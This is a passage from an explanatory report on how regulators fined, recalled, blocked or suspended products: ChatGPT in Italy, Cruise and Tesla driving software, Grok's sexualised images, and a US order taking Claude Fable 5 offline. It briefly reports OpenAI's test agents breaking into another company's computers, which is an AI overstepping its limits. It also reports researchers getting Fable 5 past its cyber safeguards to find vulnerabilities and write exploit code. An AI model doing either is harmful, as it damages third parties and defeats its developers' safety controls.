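The Garante continued investigating OpenAI after ChatGPT returned. On 20 December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023. Of this, €9 million was for the lack of a proven legal basis and the missing notices and age checks. Another €5.68 million was for the mishandled information campaign, and €320,000 was for failing to report the March 2023 bug to the Garante. OpenAI also had to run a new six-month campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and the internet.

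OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The judge considered only whether the Garante was the right authority to punish OpenAI, not whether the company had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose EU base is in one member state answers mainly to that state's authority. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024.

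The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. It had already sent the Irish authority the complaint about false output, an alleged violation it regarded as continuing. The judge rejected the distinction and held that the Garante had to have issued a final decision before OpenAI acquired its EU base, a deadline it missed by nine months. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

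The judgment means the Garante can no longer fine companies based elsewhere in the EU for most cross-border violations, even ones that began before they had an EU base, unless it reaches a decision in time. But the judge noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection. In an emergency the Garante could therefore order another temporary stop, a more drastic measure than the ordinary fine, which it would have to leave to Ireland.

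### DeepSeek, and whether the Garante became more cautious

Six weeks after announcing the OpenAI fine, the Garante blocked another popular chatbot. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model in January 2025 that made its app one of the most downloaded in the world. The Garante asked what personal data the app collected and where that data was stored. The companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, two days after announcing its questions, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

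This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Garante had become afraid to act. It treated OpenAI and DeepSeek differently, but the companies had also responded to it differently. OpenAI offered to cooperate within days, so the Garante could negotiate changes and fine it for past violations. DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it, which left little to negotiate. From February 2024, Ireland was also mainly responsible for overseeing OpenAI's continuing conduct, so the lack of a second Italian ban is weak evidence that the Garante feared side effects.

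Growing dependence could also explain the pattern, since many Italians used ChatGPT for work by 2025, while DeepSeek's app was only weeks old. The record gives this explanation little support. In its April 2023 order, the Garante justified lifting the ban by citing OpenAI's willingness to protect people's data, and did not mention the disruption to users or businesses. Officials may still have considered that disruption, because Matteo Salvini, then deputy prime minister, had publicly called the ban disproportionate. When the Garante set the fine in 2024, it treated the violations as more serious partly because ChatGPT had 1.8 million Italian users. A large user base can therefore lead a regulator to impose a heavier fine, which does not cut anyone off, even if it also makes the regulator hesitate to impose a ban.

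## Tesla and Cruise: recalls and licence suspensions for automated driving

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars and licenses the companies that make and sell ordinary ones. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The DMV also threatened to suspend Tesla's licences over the marketing of its driver-assistance software, but that case took more than three years and ended with Tesla still selling cars. The federal road safety regulator got Tesla to recall two million cars, which their owners could keep driving.

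### The Cruise suspension

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped. It then began to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met officials from the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) said that the company had shown them video that ended at the first stop and had not told them that the car moved again. The department heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video over a bad internet connection, but that nobody had pointed out the dragging.

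On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives as the main reasons that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver inside. The suspension had no end date, and asking for a hearing would not pause it. Cruise would get its permits back only after it had fixed the problems to the department's satisfaction.

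The state's regulations left the DMV less choice than usual, because under them it "shall immediately suspend or revoke" a testing permit when public safety requires this. A binding rule makes a threat more credible, but the DMV still had to judge whether safety required a suspension.

The DMV had also tried a milder measure first. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet in San Francisco, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise had about 400 robotaxis nationwide, so few people could have relied on the service that the suspension took away, and San Francisco still had buses, taxis and a rival robotaxi company, Waymo. In the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu applauded the suspension and again asked another state agency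 to reverse its approval of unlimited robotaxi expansion.

The consequences for Cruise were much larger. It stopped its driverless service nationwide within days, and in November it recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded after a crash. It dismissed about 900 employees in December. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits in California.

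So the side effects fell mostly on Cruise's employees, and its passengers lost little. This made a full suspension easy for the DMV, though the department never gave passengers' low dependence on Cruise as a reason, and it might have done the same to a bigger service after such a crash.

### The case against Tesla's licences

Tesla's offence was in its advertising. Its Autopilot software steers, brakes and accelerates on highways, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals on city streets. Both are Level 2 systems, so a human driver has to supervise them constantly. But from May 2021, Tesla's website described a system that could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

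The California DMV began the case with its *Accusation* (2022), which it amended in November 2023. At a hearing in July 2025 it asked for a 30-day suspension, according to ABC30's *CA DMV claims Tesla misled drivers on Autopilot capabilities*. Tesla argued that it had clearly told drivers to supervise the software, that its advertising was protected free speech, and that California had implicitly approved the names by not objecting sooner. In November, Judge Juliet Cox sided with the DMV and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars.

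On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, so that suspension would never take effect. It stayed the suspension of the sales licence for 90 days. According to The Deep Dive's *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now*, Tesla had 60 days to report either that it no longer used the name "Autopilot" for software that needs constant supervision, or that the software no longer needed such supervision. The DMV would reply within 15 days and, if satisfied, make this stay permanent too.

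The California DMV's written announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), discusses road safety and says that Tesla could resolve the matter with "simple steps". It does not mention jobs, or customers who would be unable to buy a car. The department's director, Steve Gordon, revealed a little more when he spoke to reporters. *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales* (Mui and Nieves, 2025) quotes him as saying, "They're very important to the state. We want to be fair to them." *Tesla Ordered To Rename Autopilot Or Face Sales Suspension In California* (Stumpf, 2025) quotes him as adding that "the leverage via the sales channel was sufficient to get compliance".

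Tesla had been more open about side effects, warning that limits on making or selling its cars would have major consequences for the state's economy, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. The article puts the workforce at Tesla's Californian factory and its 60 shops at more than 33,000. Tesla registered more than 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, or about 15,000 a month, so a 30-day sales suspension would have delayed or prevented roughly 15,000 purchases. The factory can build more than 650,000 cars a year, or about 54,000 a month. Closing it for the same period would have affected over three times as many cars, including many for buyers in other states.

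On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep both licences. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" during the proceedings. But in February it also asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Konnath (2026) in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*.

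The threat worked, but Tesla only had to give up a word to comply. Thirty days of Californian sales come to about 1% of the cars Tesla delivers worldwide in a year, which is still a lot to lose by refusing. When complying is that easy, even a small chance of a suspension is enough. The result is weak evidence of whether Tesla would have given up something valuable, such as the software itself, under the same threat.

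### Why the DMV treated the two companies differently

Regulators may have treated Cruise and Tesla differently because more depended on Tesla, which had a large factory and the best-selling car in its segment, while Cruise had a few hundred cars. But the cases differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence on its own.

A Cruise robotaxi had dragged someone underneath it, and the DMV thought this might happen again. Keeping the robotaxis off the road removed that danger at once. Suspending Tesla's sales would have left every Tesla already in California on the road with Autopilot still working, so it would have punished the company without protecting many people. Even a regulator that didn't care about jobs or buyers would have had more reason to act quickly against Cruise than against Tesla.

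A company's candour also matters. The DMV treated Cruise's silence about the dragging as a separate ground for suspension, because the regulator depended on the company's information to judge whether the cars were safe. Tesla, by contrast, disputed the case openly. A regulator can negotiate a fix with a company that disagrees with it, but it has trouble relying on promises from a company it believes has hidden the facts.

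The DMV also had different legal powers in the two cases, which accounts for much of the difference in speed. It could suspend driverless permits at once, whereas disciplining a car maker often requires approval from an administrative judge, according to Transport Topics. It also couldn't use a driverless permit to control Autopilot, because California's driverless rules don't cover systems that need a human driver.

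Comparing Tesla's two licences is a better test. The offence, the company and the judge's proposed penalty were the same for both, yet the DMV spared the factory completely and kept the sales suspension as a threat. Fear of side effects can explain that difference, since closing the factory would have hurt more people, whereas candour and the seriousness of the offence cannot. But a sales suspension is also the more natural penalty for misleading buyers, and Gordon explained the choice by saying it would be enough. His remark about Tesla's importance to the state could equally refer to jobs, tax revenue or politics. The evidence that side effects influenced the DMV is therefore suggestive, and it is stronger for the choice between the licences than for the contrast with Cruise.

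### A recall by software update

In August 2021 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autopilot's steering function encountered stationary emergency vehicles. By late 2023 it had concluded that the software let drivers stop paying attention too easily. After two months of meetings, Tesla agreed to a recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed on 12 December, covers 2,031,220 cars. In it, the company called the recall voluntary and said it did not agree with the agency's analysis.

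Legally, a recall by software update is like any other. The manufacturer reports a safety defect, writes to the owners, repairs the cars for free and tells NHTSA each quarter how many it has repaired. But the car downloads the repair over the internet, so nobody has to take it to a garage. Tesla planned to start sending the update on or shortly after the day it filed, two months before it posted letters to owners. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the update had reached 90% of the cars by the first quarterly report, in May 2024, and 98.8% by January 2026.

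Tesla drivers lost almost nothing in the recall, since they kept their cars and Autopilot, with more warnings and checks. A recall is drastic when it takes a product out of use. This one was closer to a compulsory repair, so fear of disruption gives a regulator no reason to avoid recalls of this kind.

The recall was also cheap for Tesla. If each car had needed a garage visit costing $100 (an invented figure), the recall would have cost about $200 million. A company that can fix a defect with a software update has less to fear from a recall, and so less reason to find the defect before selling the car.

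Tesla's update had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not notice that they have switched off the automatic steering | An optional setting that switches off the speed control too, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls such as lights |
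| Drivers may stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers may stop paying attention later | A one-week ban from Autopilot after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Drivers may miss the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two of the models |

### Crashes after the update

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot and opened a new one into whether the recall had fixed the problem. It published its crash analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the same day. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside several hundred, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the evidence was unclear, and sorted 467 into three types. In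 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

Many of these crashes looked avoidable. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where NHTSA could work out when the hazard became visible, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with software they could use almost anywhere.

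NHTSA soon found crashes of the same three types in cars that had received the update.

| Type of crash | Before the update, January 2018 to August 2023 | With the update installed, preliminary count in spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in front of it | 211 | 9 |
| Car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 6 |
| Driver unknowingly switched off the automatic steering | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

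These counts don't show that the update failed. Crashes of these types averaged about 17 a month in the last year of the earlier review, and four or five a month among updated cars. This apparently large improvement is uncertain because the later count was preliminary and many cars did not get the update until weeks after the recall began. NHTSA also had no reliable crash rate for either period, partly because Tesla's systems mostly record crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and miss some of those. To make a fairer comparison, it asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without the update.

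The agency had other reasons for doubt. The setting meant to alert drivers that steering had switched off was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. NHTSA tested the old and updated software with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. Tesla had also sent out separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had left them out of the recall. Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" there was much analysis proving the changes would improve safety.

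NHTSA could in principle have sought a stronger remedy by pressing Tesla to switch off the automatic steering until it had a better fix. Drivers would have lost a convenience but kept a working car, so fear of collateral damage doesn't explain the weaker remedy well. Tesla's resistance explains it better. The company rejected the agency's analysis, and an order it had not agreed to could have led to a long court fight, while the negotiated update began reaching cars immediately. But Tesla had proposed that remedy itself, and NHTSA was still investigating in December 2025, two years after the recall, whether it worked.

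Other cases suggest that remote fixes sometimes work. In 2026 NHTSA ended an investigation into a feature for moving a Tesla remotely, after the company had updated the software and the agency had found no major crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the agency also closed a power-steering investigation covering about 376,000 Teslas after a remote recall. But NHTSA has doubted a Waymo update as well as Tesla's. In November 2026, CBT News reported a new inquiry into Waymo's software fix for robotaxis that broke the rules around school buses. Most of the incidents had happened after the company finished installing the fix.

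### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA is also investigating FSD, and its most advanced inquiry concerns driving when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view. The software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and finds that in the crashes it reviewed the software either missed the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla began working on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

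In March 2026 the agency upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA was still asking Tesla for evidence in July. Another inquiry, which began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million cars, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. In October 2026 the agency opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. Their finding doesn't establish that the software caused the crashes, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to check.

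The visibility inquiry could lead to a more expensive recall than the one in 2023. Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". If NHTSA decides that better software can't make up for what the cameras miss, Tesla might have to add sensors to millions of cars or stop people from using FSD in poor visibility. Many of them paid for FSD, so NHTSA would have to weigh the disruption to drivers, which the Autopilot update let it avoid.

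## Grok and sexualised images: blocking a chatbot or blocking a platform

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X could ask the chatbot Grok to undress someone in a photo. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. Users made sexualised pictures of adults and children and shared them on X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). Not every sexualised image is illegal, and British and European regulators have said only that some of these may be.

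Regulators had to decide how much to block. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* (2026) explains that xAI built Grok as a separate assistant and that X then embedded a version in the social network, which gave it a much wider audience. An authority could target one function (editing photos of real people), the product (Grok) or the whole platform (X). Many people follow news and politics on X, and public bodies post announcements there, so blocking X would hurt many people who had never used Grok.

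Suppose (the numbers are invented) that out of every 1,000 people on X, 200 use Grok, 50 of those edit photos of real people with it, and five of the 50 make abusive images.

| What the order blocks | Abusers affected | Other people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Editing photos of real people | 5 | 45 |
| Grok | 5 | 195 |
| X | 5 | 995 |

The narrowest order looks best here, but it needs the company's cooperation. Internet providers can block a website without its owner's help, but they can't remove one feature from it. A regulator that wants only the feature gone has to get the company to build a filter and then check that it works. A block on X would also stop people from spreading the images there, whichever tool they used to make them.

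### The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia's communications ministry temporarily banned Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it the next day. *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that no country had blocked Grok before. The Indonesian ministry said it was protecting women, children and the wider community from fake pornography, and it asked X to explain what had happened (*Musk's Grok AI blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexual images*, Bloomberg, 2026).

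Malaysia's regulator objected that xAI relied mainly on users to report abuse and had not dealt with the risks in the tool's design. The regulator intended to keep the block until xAI had better technical safeguards, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026).

News reports describe both measures as blocks on Grok, not on X. It is less clear what happened to the version of Grok inside X. Blocking Grok's own website and app wouldn't block that version, so people in those countries could have kept using it unless X switched it off.

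The two governments may have left X unblocked because so many people use it. But they may also have blocked only Grok because it was the product at fault, and the reasons they gave were all about the images.

### Britain's power to block X

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. The main questions are whether X properly assessed the risk of such images, took proportionate steps to keep people from seeing them, and removed them quickly.

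If Ofcom finds a violation, it can order specific fixes and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its most drastic option is to ask a court for "business disruption measures". Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that a court can order payment companies or advertisers to stop doing business with a platform, or internet providers to block it in Britain. These orders are for the most serious cases of continuing violation, and the court must find them appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in Britain.

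In October 2026, Ofcom's online safety director wrote to a House of Lords committee to explain why these powers are hard to use (*Online Safety Act*, Griffiths, 2026). Ofcom can start the court process only while a site is still breaking the law, so a site can escape by blocking British visitors, even if it could easily let them back in later. A court can make an interim order before an investigation ends, but Ofcom needs about as much evidence for that as for a full order.

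Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom apply for an interim order in urgent cases as soon as it has grounds to suspect a violation. Ofcom would still have to go through a court, so he also raised the idea of a new power to require urgent interim action from a company directly. This would give Ofcom an intermediate measure it could use in days.

These limits could explain why Ofcom hasn't sought a block on X, even if Ofcom had no fear of side effects. X announced changes to Grok within three days of the investigation's start, and Ofcom would have had to show that the company was still breaking the law despite them. But a judge deciding whether a block is proportionate would probably consider its side effects on X's British users, and a regulator that expected to lose on that point might never apply.

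Ofcom also had fewer possible targets than Indonesia and Malaysia. On 3 February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation. Ofcom could therefore pursue X but not the separate Grok assistant. The only block it could seek was on X, which would do more collateral damage than blocking the assistant alone.

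Fines are milder, but Ofcom has had trouble collecting them. By October it had imposed 31 fines under the act on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, contributing £135,000, or less than 2% of the total. Most of the fines so far went to small services based overseas. Griffiths expects large companies to pay more readily, since they usually have British assets that a court can seize.

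Ofcom planned to test Grok on X in February and March using its own accounts. On 14 October it narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints about such content. By then it had found that people could still view pornography on X through some accounts with no age check in certain circumstances. X had fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. But nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had issued no provisional finding on the sexualised images.

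### The European Commission's investigation

The Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also extended a 2023 investigation into how X recommends posts.

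The DSA requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave a chatbot out of their risk reports by treating it as a separate product. The Commission had not decided the case by early December 2026.

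### Whether the blocks brought faster change

The company changed Grok twice in the first half of January.

| January 2026 | What authorities did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom contacted X | |
| 8 | | Limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers |
| 10 | Indonesia blocked Grok | |
| 11 | Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opened its investigation | |
| By 15 | | Said it had stopped the tool from putting real people in revealing clothing, partly by blocking requests according to the user's location |
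| 26 | The Commission opened its investigation | |

The first change, which BOL News' *Grok AI temporary restricted in Malaysia over explicit content* (2026) dates to 8 January, came before any country had blocked Grok and left the tool available to anyone willing to pay. The second change, which went further, came within five days of the first block and within three days of Ofcom's formal investigation, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* attributes the second change to pressure from European regulators.

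Neither change solved the problem. The second reportedly covered Grok's public posts on X but not the Grok assistant there, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. Later that month, a Commission official said X's measures had not convinced the Commission.

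In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said those people had not consented. The article doesn't date the findings, so they may predate some of X's restrictions.

The blocks cut off access to Grok, which an investigation doesn't do, but there is no good evidence that they made the company change the product any faster. Ofcom also got X to make some changes without a block. Besides repairing its age checks, X made commitments in May about illegal hate and terrorist content, and by October it had met the agreed targets for reviewing users' reports more quickly. Like Tesla's decision to drop a name, these changes probably cost the company little.

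Two countries acting against the same company on the same weekend are too few to settle the question. The scandal was at its height, and the company was under pressure from the press and the public as well as from governments. It may also have feared that larger countries would copy the blocks, as OpenAI had reason to fear in 2023.

Researchers could have learned more by sending the same requests to Grok on the same day from many countries, including some where no authority had acted. More frequent refusals in countries where a regulator was investigating would have suggested that the investigation had helped, whereas equal refusal rates everywhere would have suggested that the company was responding to the scandal as a whole.

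### Free speech and American pressure

When a British ban on X became a possibility in January, Musk said Britain wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). This objection is separate from concerns about disruption. Even if everyone on X could move to another network overnight and a ban disrupted very little, a government would still have closed a place where people criticise it. Turning off Grok's ability to undress people in images would largely avoid both problems.

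European regulators also face intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the DSA, according to Vergnolle. Because this pressure is against enforcement in general, choosing a narrower measure might not relieve it. A regulator that gave in to it would hesitate to impose a fine as well as a ban.

Ofcom's published summary of the case doesn't mention the disruption that blocking X would cause. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, used the phrase "collateral damage" in January, but she was talking about the rights of women and children harmed by X's services. Fear of disruption may still have influenced officials privately. But legal limits, free speech and American pressure could each explain why X stayed online, and there is more public evidence for all three.

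### The EU's ban on a function

The scandal also led the EU to change its AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their consent. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) calls the prohibition direct fallout from the scandal.

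The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies to what a system does in practice, and companies may still develop the technical capability to generate images. A provider breaks the rule if it supplies a system intended to make the forbidden material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These could include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that it notices or that others report.

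The ban removes an app from the market entirely if its only function is to undress people in images. A general chatbot such as Grok can stay on the market if its safeguards are good enough, but supplying it in the EU would be illegal if xAI refused to add them. Under this narrower rule, xAI therefore still risks losing the EU market for all of Grok, but it can avoid that by fixing one function.

Under the regulation, a business that uses an AI system for lawful purposes doesn't break the ban, even if the provider failed to add the safeguards. For example, an office that drafts letters with an unsafe chatbot can legally keep using it, but it would lose the service if an authority took the chatbot off the market.

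The regulation describes the ban as a "closely tailored" limit on free expression and on the freedom to run a business. The ban exempts material made with the person's consent, unrealistic images such as cartoons, and some medical uses. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and added it through the wrong process, since the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another rule or should have enforced the DSA more vigorously.

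National authorities enforce the ban together with the AI Office, the Commission body that also oversees general-purpose models. They can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. If app stores and search engines stop listing an app, it loses most of its users even if nobody can find its owner.

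Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites were still available in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most relied on users to confirm that they had consent. In a test using an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person, none of ten sites refused because of the content, and six showed a nude result for free.

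It is too early to judge enforcement after one morning, and the test can't prove the sites would do the same with a photo of a real person. But hardly anyone would suffer if these sites closed, so fear of side effects doesn't explain well why they are still online. Regulators first have to establish how the sites process real photos, and then reach whoever runs them. At least two sites sent pictures to a model labelled Qwen. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops Qwen, has published the model's weights, so the operators could set up the same service again under another name.

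## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, and Washington's response to OpenAI a month later

Italy's order against ChatGPT and the Asian blocks on Grok each cut off users in one country. In June 2026, a US government order took two AI models offline for everyone in the world, including the Americans it did not cover. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and the federal government apparently issued no order.

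On 9 June Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, especially for cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 has fewer.

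Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury secretary, and White House officials met about it on Friday 12 June. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company turned both models off for every customer.

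The government lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### An export control on some users that stopped all of them

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. It normally requires licences for items on a public list, but it can also send an "is informed" letter to a single company, as it did to Anthropic. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes such a letter as a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction.

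The controls also apply inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A French engineer working in California on a temporary visa therefore counted as a foreign user, and so did Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a foreign engineer in California. Even a nationality check that caught 99% of foreign users would have let many through. If Fable 5 had 100 million foreign users (an invented number), a million would still have had access, each of them a possible violation.

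Many requests also come from software that businesses have connected to the model, so Anthropic can't see who is behind them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that foreign staff could reach the models through sales platforms, coding tools or automated agents. To comply, Anthropic would have needed every business customer to check its own users first.

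The order was legally a licence requirement for some users, but it had the effect of a worldwide recall. Fable 5 runs on servers that customers reach over the internet, so ending the supply also ended all existing use. When a car maker stops selling a car, by contrast, the ones already on the road keep running.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited a law that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner in the world. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering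 a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The Commerce Department could respond that foreign developers with access to a model can copy it through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* considers this argument weak. The deemed export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

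On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but few of them can have come to depend on it in the three days it was available. The company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, so most people could go back to the model they had been using the week before. Businesses whose software switched automatically to the latest model risked an interruption, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to find and reroute those connections. No one seems to have measured the damage as economists did for Italy's suspension of ChatGPT.

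The timing fits the earlier calculation that a shutdown is least disruptive just after launch, because dependence grows over time. But no official gave low dependence as a reason for acting quickly.

European officials and politicians criticized the order. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the ban a "wake-up call" and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral AI in Paris.

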